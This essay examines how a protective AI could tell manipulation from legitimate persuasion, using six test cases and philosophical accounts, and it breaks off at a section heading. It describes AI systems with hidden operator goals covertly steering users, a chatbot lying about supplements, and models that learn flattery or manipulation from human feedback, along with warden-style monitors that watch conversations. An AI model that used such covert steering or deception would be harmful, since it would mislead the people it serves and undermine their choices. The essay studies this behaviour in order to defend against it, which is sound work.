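# How a protective AI can tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion

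## The task of an AI that protects its user's beliefs

An AI defender is an AI system that acts for one person and protects their beliefs and choices from manipulation by others, including other AI systems. People now take advice on money, health, politics and work from chatbots, and whoever instructs a chatbot can give it a purpose that its users don't know about. A second AI that answers only to the user could protect them from this kind of manipulation. But if it blocked every attempt to change the user's mind, it would also keep them from learning anything. The defender has to let honest argument through, so it needs a way to tell honest argument from manipulation.

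### Filters, advisors and monitors

Defenders differ in what they are allowed to do. A filter, such as an email spam filter, withholds messages from the person. Google (2024) reports that Gmail's defences stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That is the company's own figure, and junk mail is much easier to catch than a plausible argument for a bad conclusion. An advisor lets the message through and comments on it, as a chatbot does when someone pastes in a broker's letter and asks what the letter leaves out.

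A monitor watches a whole conversation, or a relationship over months, and warns the person when a pattern looks wrong. Scam Detection on Android phones does this during calls. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the feature is off by default and runs only on calls that look like possible scams, never on calls with the user's contacts. Exempting contacts makes sense for telephone fraud, but a similar exemption would make less sense for an AI companion that the user has talked to every evening for a year.

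Researchers have begun to build tools that warn people about manipulation during conversations with AI. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads the whole conversation between a person and an AI. After each of the AI's messages, the warden either sends the person a private note or stays silent. It cannot block messages or see the other model's private reasoning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat interface that names and explains the manipulative tactics in each reply and keeps a running summary of them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) presents an animated dog in the browser that alerts the user when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) detects one of five patterns, such as flattery or a bias towards one brand.

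A protective AI can raise a false alarm by treating legitimate persuasion as manipulation, or miss manipulation and let it pass. A low rate of one error means little until the other is known, because a filter could avoid all misses by blocking everything or all false alarms by blocking nothing. Wachowiak and colleagues looked for both errors. When their protective AI, the warden, was present, the success rate of AIs with a hidden goal fell from 65.4% to 30.4%, and that of honest assistants fell by 8.6 percentage points. These figures don't measure the warden's error rates directly, because people can ignore a correct warning. In a task where participants chose between two job candidates, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In an investment task, it sometimes described an honest assistant's interest in the best expected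 return as a possible attempt to manipulate.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion is the broadest of the terms. Wachowiak and colleagues, following El-Sayed and colleagues, define it as "a way of exerting influence to shape a belief or action". Rational persuasion is influence through evidence and argument that the person can examine and reject. Deception is trying to make someone believe something false. Coercion is influence by force or threat. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), count incentives as coercive when they are so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them. Manipulation is illegitimate influence that uses neither force nor open threat.

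Defining manipulation as "illegitimate" influence does not tell an AI how to detect it. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to definitions of this type, which he compares to defining murder as wrongful homicide, because they contain a verdict but not the facts that would justify it. An AI needs something it can look for in the message, the sender or the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the question of which forms of influence are manipulative the identification question, and separates it from the evaluation question of when and why manipulation is wrong. A protective AI faces the identification question with every message, and philosophers have not agreed on an answer.

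El-Sayed and colleagues offer facts to look for. They define manipulation as misrepresenting facts and appealing to cognitive biases (regular errors in human thinking) and heuristics (mental shortcuts), which makes deception a special case of manipulation. A still simpler rule would count any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion as manipulation, but that rule would cover a lot of behavior that hardly anyone considers manipulative, such as dressing well for a job interview. A protective AI that followed it would warn the interviewer about a candidate's good suit, because the candidate wears it to make an impression and it is poor evidence of what they are like on other days.

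A full account of the difference between manipulation and legitimate persuasion would include a theory of good reasoning and of what a person truly values, precise enough for a machine to apply. The part about reasoning, a theory of rational agency, would specify how far a given piece of evidence should change a belief, which arguments are sound, and when fear, guilt or sympathy fits the facts well enough to deserve weight in a decision. The part about values would specify what a person is after when her wants conflict, whether the standard is what she wants today or what she would want after long thought, and which changes in her values count as growth and which as damage. A protective AI could then compare how a message affects its user with how it should affect her.

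Nobody has a full theory of manipulation, partly because the word "reason" covers many things. The encyclopedia lists objective, subjective, strategic, procedural, substantive, ecological, moral and prudential notions, and raises the question of which ones manipulation interferes with. The answer matters in practice. Suppose a message talks a nurse out of joining a strike by dwelling on the pay she would lose. It may serve her prudential reasons, which concern her own interest, but lead her away from her moral ones. A protective AI with such a theory would know which to protect, or how to weigh them.

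### Where the problem came from

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on philosophy and AI safety, gave the problem its present form in 2018. He started from a known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered in ways a person would hardly notice. Classifiers also become unreliable when their inputs differ from their training data. Dai saw no reason to think that human values are different. He suggested that people who judge by their values judge sensibly in situations like those in which they formed them, and almost at random elsewhere.

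A new and irresistible pastime, a sudden gain in power, or a wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical argument might corrupt a person's values. An AI that sincerely tried to please its user could introduce one of these by accident. Dai treated that danger separately from deliberate attempts by AIs to corrupt people's values. The subject of this report grew out of the question of how people can defend themselves against such attempts.

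He thought that attackers had the advantage. Manipulating a person is an optimisation problem with a measurable goal, since the attacker can check whether the target has accepted the intended value or begun to act in the attacker's interest. The defender has no such measure, because it is unclear how to distinguish manipulation from useful information or discussion. Cutting off all outside contact would work, provided that it included contact with other people, who might be passing on an AI's arguments, but it would also end most of the person's moral development. That loss would fall mainly on people with complicated values and real doubts about them, because people who are sure of their values would see little to lose.

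Some of the AI safety researchers who answered Dai thought people were less like image classifiers than he believed, because people can reason explicitly as well as react, and can notice when a gut feeling and an argument disagree. Dai agreed that this check prevents much manipulation by other humans, but he doubted that it would work against a much stronger optimiser, since feeling and argument can be wrong in the same direction. He later debated with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, whether an equally capable AI on the user's side would be enough protection.

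A deeper objection was that a picture of a bus has a correct label for the classifier to get wrong, but if a person's values are themselves the standard, it is unclear what correct answer they could get wrong. Dai replied tentatively that philosophical reasoning might show which of our values are less arbitrary than others and how to extend them to strange cases. If he is right, the idea of corrupted values, as opposed to merely changed ones, already depends on part of the full account.

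*Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes that draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, lists four ways to intervene. Developers could avoid building very persuasive systems, or people could spend less time with them. Society could learn to recognise manipulative systems and ban or label them. Engineers could build machine-learning systems that separate manipulative from usefully informative content at scale, and individuals could use them to filter what they read and watch. Finally, people could get other help, such as a way to verify that they are talking to a human, or training in critical thinking.

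The sorting system is the first full outline of a protective AI. It leaves the decision to the individual, whereas society would decide on a ban or a label. Barnes also calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations between paid participants and an AI, with the participant reporting an opinion after each one. That would be plenty of data for training a system to persuade. Teaching a system to explain things correctly is harder, which gives the attacker an advantage. She regarded this difference as a special case of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. She thought it very likely that protection against manipulative systems would require progress on alignment.

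### How persuasive AI is now

When Barnes wrote, she could find no clear example of an easy, scalable way to change minds, and American political canvassing seemed to have little effect. The evidence changed with *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win bonuses. In a test with real money, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, against 6.6% for professional canvassers. But the lead disappeared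 against coached debaters when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments also tested only text conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers as participants.

For a defender, the likely source of the lead matters more than its size. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the slowed version about 12, and for both humans and machines the number of claims was closely correlated with the change in attitude. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were not separating true claims from false ones themselves, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to their sense that the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match).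 Poonsiriwong and colleagues found something similar when they planted manipulative turns in conversations about trip planning and work research, and 80% of their 150 participants flagged none of them. A defender also can't treat persuasiveness as the warning sign, because the most persuasive systems rapidly supply relevant facts, which is also what a person would hope to get from an honest expert.

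### Six test cases

Any proposed criterion for manipulation has to give a sensible verdict on particular messages. The following six make up the test.

- The medicine claim: A chatbot on a supplement seller's website tells a man with high blood pressure that the seller's capsules can replace his prescribed tablets. They cannot, and the seller knows it.
- The guilt trip: A charity's AI fundraiser tells a woman who has just declined to give that she spent more on coffee this week than a child's vaccine costs, and that she should be ashamed of herself. The sum is correct, and the fundraiser makes no secret of wanting her money.
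- The selected facts: A voter asks a campaign's AI assistant about a planned bypass and receives six true, well-sourced facts in its favour. The assistant also holds an equally well-sourced finding that the road would double traffic in the next town, and leaves it out.
- The smoking warning: A health service's app shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung beside accurate figures for his own risk. He already knew the figures, and it is the photograph that makes him stop.
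- The ethics talk: Over three weeks an AI companion chats warmly with a student about animals, duty and fairness, and offers only arguments that some serious philosopher would defend. Its operator chose the conclusion before the first message, and the companion steers every conversation towards it without telling her.
- The eager teacher: A teacher badly wants a pupil to understand why there is no largest prime number, and tries jokes, praise and four different explanations. She too knows from the start which conclusion he should reach, but she would be disappointed if he merely took her word for it.

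Most people would call the medicine claim manipulation and the teacher's lesson legitimate, so a criterion that reversed either verdict would be suspect. The cases in between are less settled. Guilt trips are a standard example of manipulation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that inducing guilt may not be manipulative when the other person is about to do something seriously immoral. It leaves open whether merely selecting true information can manipulate. It treats graphic warnings about smoking as not obviously manipulative, even when they teach the viewer nothing new.

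A protective AI may need one of three levels of knowledge to tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion. It may need a full account of good reasoning and of what the user really values, if nobody can recognise bad influence on a mind without one. It may need only a short definition of manipulation, such as influence that is hidden from the person, which leaves open the larger questions about reason and value. Or it may need no definition and rely on proxies, which are measurable features, such as a rhetorical technique or a sudden change in belief, that accompany manipulation often enough for a machine to act on them.

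## Influence that bypasses reason or exploits bias

Honest argument works through a person's reasoning, so it is natural to define manipulation as influence that bypasses or damages that reasoning. Philosophers have developed this idea into three related definitions: manipulation as bypassing deliberation, as exploiting biases and other weaknesses, and as tricking people into a faulty belief, emotion or degree of attention. Each definition assumes some standard of good thinking, and the definitions that do better on the six test cases assume more demanding standards.

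### Bypassing deliberation

On the strictest version of the bypassing account, an influence is manipulative if it changes what someone does without any input from her rational deliberation. The standard example is a subliminal advert that people don't notice but that makes them want a drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such adverts and hypnosis almost certainly work far less well than people imagine. The philosopher Eric Cave has described a similar influence, "motive manipulation", which engages motives the target isn't conscious of, though he doesn't claim that all manipulation takes this form.

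A defender that used the strict version would find no manipulation in any of the six cases. The man with high blood pressure thinks about what the chatbot told him and reasons, correctly, that if the capsules can replace his tablets, he doesn't need the tablets, but the chatbot's claim about the capsules was a lie. The charity's target, the voter and the student all deliberate too, the student for three weeks.

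The account can be broadened to count any non-rational influence on deliberation as manipulation. Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" suggests this view. A defender would then flag the guilt trip, which works through shame. But it would also flag the photograph of the diseased lung, because the smoker already knew the figures, and the teacher's jokes and praise, which have no bearing on prime numbers. Someone might reply that reason includes fitting emotions, and that fear is a rational response to a real risk of lung disease. That is plausible, but the defender would then have to work out which emotions are fitting, which is close to its original question.

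Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, offers the most useful criticism for people who design AI. He takes "bypassing rationality" to mean bypassing conscious deliberation, and argues that this criterion misses some manipulation and wrongly includes some innocent influence. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without bypassing deliberation. A teenager who takes a cigarette because his friends would otherwise mock him may have thought about it clearly. But people accept much testimony (what others tell them) at face value if the source seems credible. They don't consciously weigh a stranger's directions to the station, for example, and the stranger hasn't manipulated them. Counting accepted testimony as manipulation would be a serious problem for an AI defender, since people often ask chatbots questions to avoid working out the answers themselves. A user who trusts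 the defender's warnings is also accepting testimony, so a defender that applied the criterion strictly would have to flag its own warnings as manipulation.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a milder version. His working definition, quoted in Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), is that influence is manipulative in so far as it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. Because this requires only sufficient engagement, the smart suit at a job interview is not manipulative. Neither, probably, is the lung photograph, which comes with accurate figures and leaves the smoker time to think. The guilt trip might well be manipulative. The ethics talk easily meets the standard, because the companion appeals to the student's capacity for reflection every evening.

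Cohen argues that prevailing conventions, which vary with the relationship and the setting, determine how much engagement is sufficient. That could help a defender, which might learn the conventions from examples without a theory of rationality. But there are few settled conventions about how an AI companion may talk to a student for three weeks. Sunstein himself doubts that the everyday concept has a precise definition, and proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, which would need only an approximate definition. A court can work with an approximate definition because it hears a few cases, after the event, with arguments from both sides, whereas a filter has to decide about every message before the user sees it.

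### Exploiting biases and weaknesses

In 1978 Joel Rudinow, in one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation, defined it as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The target may still be able to think well. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, who wants every treatment that might improve her health or extend her life. Her doctor expects her to live six months at most, thinks one expensive treatment would be wasted on her, and has already decided not to give it. To avoid hurting her, he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, when he could just as truthfully have said that 90% do. She decides that the treatment is too risky. People judge the same odds differently depending on how they are worded, which psychologists call the framing effect, and the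 doctor uses this to turn her against something that she would want by her own standards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that deliberately choosing one wording can be manipulative, though some people conclude that it can't be because the doctor has to word the figure somehow. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a packed underground train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that wouldn't excuse him if he deliberately bumped a rival for a job out of the door just as it closed.

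This account does poorly on the six cases because ordinary human tendencies play a part in five of them. The photograph moves the smoker more than the figures did. The voter judges the bypass by the facts in front of her, the woman gives because shame is unpleasant, the student is more open to a companion she likes, and the pupil works harder for praise. A defender could flag all five, including the teacher, or it could decide which of these tendencies count as weaknesses. Oddly, the medicine claim doesn't depend on any special weakness, since the man only has to believe what he reads about a product. Rudinow covers such cases by listing deception separately.

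A bias is by definition a departure from a standard of correct reasoning, so deciding which tendencies are weaknesses requires such a standard. One standard is a reasoner who considers all the evidence and never breaks a rule of logic or probability, but no human could meet it. In theories of bounded rationality, the standard is how well a method works for a mind with limited time and information. In theories of ecological rationality, it is how well the method fits the surroundings in which someone uses it. Many shortcuts do well by the latter two standards. For example, someone who has to guess which of two foreign cities is larger, and has heard of only one, should usually pick that one. Klenk cites work by Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein for the general point that relying on recognition is rational when recognition correlates with what one is trying to judge.

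Whether an influence counts as manipulative can depend on the standard used to judge it. Suppose a cafeteria puts the salad at eye level and a customer takes it. Robert Noggle thinks the arrangement is manipulative because the customer has responded to the salad's position, which is irrelevant to the choice. Cohen replies that people with limited attention have to rely on what stands out, and that taking the first acceptable dish is sensible in a short lunch break.

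The ecological standard does let a defender check whether confidence and accuracy go together in a particular case, without settling whether trust in a confident adviser is a bias in general. They don't go together for the supplement seller, who profits from the claim whether or not it is true, and the defender can look up the capsules. The defender can also watch for attackers who break a connection that used to hold, for example by inventing thousands of reviews so that popularity no longer indicates quality. But this kind of check requires a known answer to compare with the shortcut's result. Such answers exist for capsules and the size of cities, but there is no agreed list of correct answers about animals and duty against which to test the student's habit of trusting warm and thoughtful speakers.

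### Tricking someone into a mistake

The trickery account extends the idea of deception from false beliefs to other faulty states of mind. Noggle proposed in 1996 that norms or ideals govern beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells too much on something less relevant to the choice. Claudia Mills similarly holds that a manipulator passes off reasons he knows are bad as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds that the lapse is typically not in the target's interest, or probably isn't in the circumstances.

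Noggle asks whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's decision-making situation, so non-rational influence isn't suspect in itself. This test gives sensible verdicts where the other two accounts struggled. The medicine claim is manipulation because it gives the man a false belief. The lung photograph is legitimate because the smoker's fear now matches a risk he had known about and ignored. The teacher leaves her pupil with a true belief that he understands. Teachers sometimes tell pupils things that aren't quite true, such as that negative numbers have no square roots. Cohen quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who thought the teacher of a difficult subject must sometimes make do with inaccurate explanations. A defender would have to judge the lessons as a whole, which a filter that sees one message at a time cannot do.

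The defender needs more knowledge to judge the other three cases. All six of the campaign's facts about the bypass are true, but the voter may give them too much attention and the next town too little, depending on how much the next town's traffic matters to her. For the guilt trip, the defender has to know whether shame is a fitting response to buying coffee and refusing a charity. Guilt may be fair when the wrong is clear, but people disagree about how much anyone owes to distant children. To tell whether the student has acquired a false belief, the defender has to know what people owe to animals.

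Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle and Mills use the influencer's own ideals, so a fundraiser who sincerely believed that the woman should be ashamed would not be manipulating her. To apply this view, a protective AI would need to know what the sender believes. Jason Hanna uses an objective standard for what is faulty, so the AI would need to know the correct standard.

Judging influence by the influencer's ideals is especially awkward when the influencer is a machine. Klenk describes software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the most effective one. That version may mislead customers although nobody meant to mislead them, and it is doubtful whether an AI system has intentions at all. Dunstan (2023) defends the trickery account in *Manipulation and Influence* and extends it to "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk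 by people who don't care whether it is true. *Interpersonal Manipulation* goes further and treats the violation of norms as a side effect of manipulation rather than its aim.

Nagging and peer pressure are a separate difficulty because they need not create a faulty state of mind. Noggle revised his account in 2020, mainly to cover them. He now holds that manipulation induces mistakes, and that a person who gives in to manipulative pressure makes the mistake of acting against her better judgement.

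Cohen describes cases in which nobody seems to make a mistake of either kind. In one, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D instead of A, and Gabby is indifferent between them. Daphne recommends B, then C once it seems a sensible step from B, and then D in the same way. She gives reasonable arguments but never mentions her plan. Gabby would have accepted D from the start. If Daphne has manipulated her, as Cohen believes, a defender that looks for mistakes will miss it. An AI companion could lead the student to its operator's conclusion in the same way.

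### Manipulating with good reasons

Gorin argues that a manipulator can work entirely through good reasons and sound arguments. He considers several increasingly generous readings of the popular view that manipulation "bypasses or subverts" a person's rational capacities, and gives a counterexample to each.

If manipulators have to avoid those capacities completely, then a religious sceptic who quotes Scripture to win over devout voters isn't a manipulator, because he relies on the voters to infer that he shares their values. If manipulators have to cause a state of mind that disrupts thinking, such as panic, then Ms Jackson's doctor isn't one. A third reading requires only that the influence keep a person's capacities from serving their own beliefs and values. Gorin's counterexample is James, who will inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes that life would not be worth living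 without God. James gives him the best available arguments for atheism in the hope that he will kill himself, and Jacques does. James has not hindered Jacques's reasoning, and Jacques has acted consistently with his beliefs.

On the most generous reading, people should be guided by the reasons they actually have, including ones they don't recognise. That reading covers James's case if, as seems right, Jacques was wrong to think that atheism gave him a reason to die. Gorin still has a counterexample. A man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends that time trying to win her trust by giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks that he was manipulating her throughout.

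Each of these readings would require a defender to know more than the one before: first whether the person deliberated, then what disrupts deliberation, then what she believes and values, and finally what reasons there are, which is a large part of the full account. If Gorin is right about the friend, even that isn't enough. One could reject Gorin's verdict by arguing that the friend was only preparing to deceive her and that the advice itself was harmless. Most people would still want a warning about such a friend, and a monitor that graded each message separately couldn't give one.

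Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, with conditions that mostly concern the influencer's beliefs and motives. Cohen doubts that anyone can apply these conditions without already having an intuitive sense of what counts as manipulation. In his example, David truthfully tells Dina that going to a party would help her career, while hoping she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees manipulation if David approached Dina knowing that she was interested in him, but not if she had asked for his opinion.

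### Persuading a perfect reasoner

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone could still steer a user even if a protective AI corrected every error in her thinking. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge is a perfect Bayesian, which means that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Before hearing any evidence, she and the prosecutor both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. She cares only about reaching the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 0.5.

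He can't lie or hide results, because the law makes him report the full outcome of his investigation. But he designs the investigation: he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. The judge knows the design. With no investigation she would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor's best design always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she calculates:

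P(guilty | incriminating) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A 0.5 probability of guilt is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. If the prosecutor incriminated any more of the innocent, the probability would drop below 0.5 and she would convict nobody. Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs average out at the original 0.3, and they do, since she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The prosecutor gains because he loses no convictions when a result clears a defendant, since she would have acquitted that defendant anyway.

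The investigation also doesn't make the judge more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants in every 100. With the investigation, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is also 70. Her 30 errors are now convictions of innocent people rather than acquittals of guilty ones.

None of the three accounts gives a defender grounds to object. The judge deliberates, she has no bias, and her belief is exactly as strong as the evidence warrants. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the persuader as acting "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", but economists often use "manipulate" without implying a wrong. The argument for calling it manipulation is that he could have run an investigation that made her right every time, and chose this one for its effect on her. But she knows what he did and why, and by her own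 measure she is no worse off. As long as she knows the design, it seems more reasonable to blame the rules that let him choose the investigation than to say he manipulates her.

But if the judge mistakenly believed the investigation was perfect, she would be certain of guilt after every incriminating result, even though half of those defendants are innocent, and the trickery account would apply. The voter in the bypass case is closer to this mistaken judge, because she doesn't know how the campaign's assistant picked its six facts. The assistant is also withholding a finding it already has, which the prosecutor isn't allowed to do.

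So if manipulation requires a fault in the target's reasoning, the informed judge has not been manipulated, and helping her to reason better would change nothing. She could do better by committing in advance to a stricter rule. If she refused to convict when the probability of guilt was below 0.9, then by the same arithmetic the prosecutor's best investigation would incriminate only one innocent defendant in 21, and she would be right about 97% of the time. But she would also have to acquit a defendant whose probability of guilt was 0.8, which is a mistake by her own standard. When someone plans around her reasoning, a policy that looks irrational in a single case can protect her better than judging each case soundly.

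### What a defender could compute

Bypassing is the easiest of the three to check for, at least roughly. An advisor could ask whether a message contains any claim or argument that the user can examine, whether it leaves her time to do so, and whether she can afterwards give a reason for her decision. These checks require very little theory of rationality, but they assume that the reasons people give for their decisions are the real ones, which is often untrue.

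To test for framing and similar biases, the defender could rewrite the message and see whether the user's choice changes. For example, it could tell Ms Jackson that 90% of patients survive, or put the campaign's facts in a different order. If the two versions contain the same information and the user chooses differently, the presentation affected the choice. The test relies on only one standard of reasoning, that equivalent information should lead to the same choice. But it doesn't show which choice was better, such as whether the smoker should quit after seeing the photograph or keep smoking without it. The test also requires equivalent versions, and hardly any two ways of making a point are equivalent in three weeks of talk about fairness.

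A defender that followed the trickery account would start by checking facts. It could look up the capsules, and search for whatever the campaign left out and show it to the voter. It can settle much of this with medical and traffic studies if it can find them and judge which to trust. It would have to know or assume what the user cares about to decide which omissions matter. It would also need answers to disputed moral questions to judge the guilt trip or the ethics talk.

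To counter the prosecutor's method, the defender would instead have to estimate which investigations the sender could have run or which facts he could have presented, and how likely he would have been to send the same message if the truth were different. It could then tell the user how much the message should change her mind. The probability theory is simple, but the calculation needs information about the sender's aims and options that the message may not contain.

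## Hidden influence and the aims behind it

Unlike the judge in the prosecutor example, the voter and the student in the test cases don't know how the AI chose what to tell them. Several philosophers think this kind of ignorance is what makes an influence manipulative. If they are right, a defender could recognise manipulation just by finding out what the sender is hiding, without a theory of good reasoning.

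### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion and coercion are both open, since even a person coerced into her only acceptable option knows what is happening. A manipulator influences a person's decision without her knowledge, so she acts on someone else's plan while believing the decision was entirely her own.

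Under Susser and colleagues' definition, whether someone has been manipulated doesn't depend on how well they reason. Susser and colleagues imagine a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her until she gives in, they have tempted her but not manipulated her, because she can see what they are doing. Other friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink, which she agrees is the better choice. These friends have manipulated her, because she doesn't know that they placed the articles to influence her.

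A defender using this definition could judge the ethics talk manipulative without knowing what people owe to animals, because the companion hides its operator's plan from the student. The definition also sensibly classes the medicine claim as manipulation, since it conceals that the capsules don't work, but not the teacher's influence, since she is open about wanting her pupil to understand.

It is less clear how much a sender has to reveal. Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues think not, because smokers can easily guess that health officials want to inform and frighten them. In their view, an influence is hidden when it violates assumptions people can usually rely on. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers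 would switch to alcohol, the same pictures would be manipulative.

By this standard, the photograph in the health service's app is legitimate. But the standard works best where people share assumptions, and they don't yet share many about AI. One user may think of an AI companion as a friend with no agenda, while another may assume it is always selling something. Klenk points out that if senders must not hide a message's origin, any unlabelled AI text would be manipulative, even if it only gave a correct train time.

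### Open manipulation and unnoticed influence

The guilt trip is the main counterexample, because the fundraiser hides nothing. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father Mike, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds that Janice might know exactly why Mike is doing this and still react the same way.

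Susser and colleagues reply that a guilt trip is coercion if the person can't resist it, and that if she can but doesn't, she has simply acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits the woman who declined to give. A remark about coffee leaves her plenty of acceptable alternatives, and the price of a child's vaccine is not obviously a bad reason to donate. A defender of their view could consistently say that guilt trips are unpleasant but not manipulative. But many users would still want protection from them, so the defender would need a second criterion for open pressure.

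In another of Klenk's examples, Zaire works in online marketing and has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. The adverts affect her even though she already knows everything an advisor's warning could tell her. Yet if manipulation is hidden influence, a successful warning ends it by definition, and an advisor that had explained the adverts would have finished its job.

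Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on the target's reaction. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. By the definition, the salesman did not manipulate the buyer, though he would have acted the same way if the buyer had been fooled. The obvious fix is to count attempts at hidden influence as well as successes. A protective AI would need this fix anyway, because it has to act before anyone knows whether an attempt will succeed.

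The definition can also cover too much, since people fail to notice many innocent influences. A patient may never notice the nurse who assists at his operation, for example. Susser and colleagues require that someone intended to hide the influence. This excludes the nurse, but it means the defender has to know what the sender intended.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk defines manipulation differently, with two conditions. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and he disregards whether the method shows her any reasons she has to do so. He would have chosen the same method even if it showed her none, because he only needs it to work.

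Klenk first called this carelessness. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he gave up the word because it suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. He now calls it indifference. One example is someone who shares fake news to show which group he belongs to. Unlike a liar, he need not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but he chose the story for what it signals about him and not for any reasons it might give his readers.

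This definition accounts for the guilt trip better. A fundraiser that would use shame, flattery or a sad photograph, whichever raised the most money, is manipulative even if it discloses all three tactics. The definition also distinguishes the teacher, who wants her pupil to see the reasons, from the companion, whose operator may be satisfied with agreement for any reason.

The selected facts are harder to classify as manipulation because the second condition, as Klenk words it, concerns only the reasons in favour of what the manipulator wants. An assistant that sincerely tries to show the voter the case for the bypass isn't indifferent to those reasons, so it could leave out the traffic finding and still not count as manipulative. The condition would have to cover reasons on both sides to count this omission as manipulation.

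Elsewhere the definition is broad. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate their small children, and that many sellers may manipulate their customers. He can accept this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But a defender has to decide which of these cases deserve a warning. The health service would also be a borderline case if it picked the photograph only because the photograph did best in a trial.

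Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this user. A large difference would be a sign of indifference. An advisor could try this on the campaign's assistant by writing its own honest answer to the voter's question, and it would notice that the assistant had left out the finding about the next town. The method is much weaker for the ethics talk. Two honest philosophers would spend three weeks on animals and duty in very different ways, so a difference between the companion's talk and the defender's version would prove little. Klenk also concedes that someone still has to specify what it takes to reveal reasons, and recommends starting with the philosophical literature on evidence and good deliberation. That would bring back part of the theory of reasoning that the hidden-influence account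 avoided.

### Whose aim is it?

A chatbot may learn to flatter users because they reward flattery, just as the web-page software described earlier may end up with a misleading page that nobody planned. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on manipulation that no designer intended and describes two ways it could arise. A language model can imitate manipulative passages in its training text, and a system trained on human feedback can learn to manipulate people because doing so brings more approval, clicks or viewing time.

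Some accounts of manipulation don't depend on what the machine intends. Klenk suggests asking what function a feature serves. If a "watch next video" button is there to keep people watching and not to show them why the next video is worth watching, it is manipulative in his sense, whatever its designers were thinking. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) goes further and separates manipulating from having been manipulated. He argues that Othello would have been treated just as badly if Iago had been an android. He defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains in the right way. This makes the machine's mind irrelevant, but a defender would have to know what counts as an injustice, which is a question about values.

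Carroll and colleagues take a more technical approach and divide manipulation into four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss how to measure each one and whether it belongs in a definition.

### Incentives without minds

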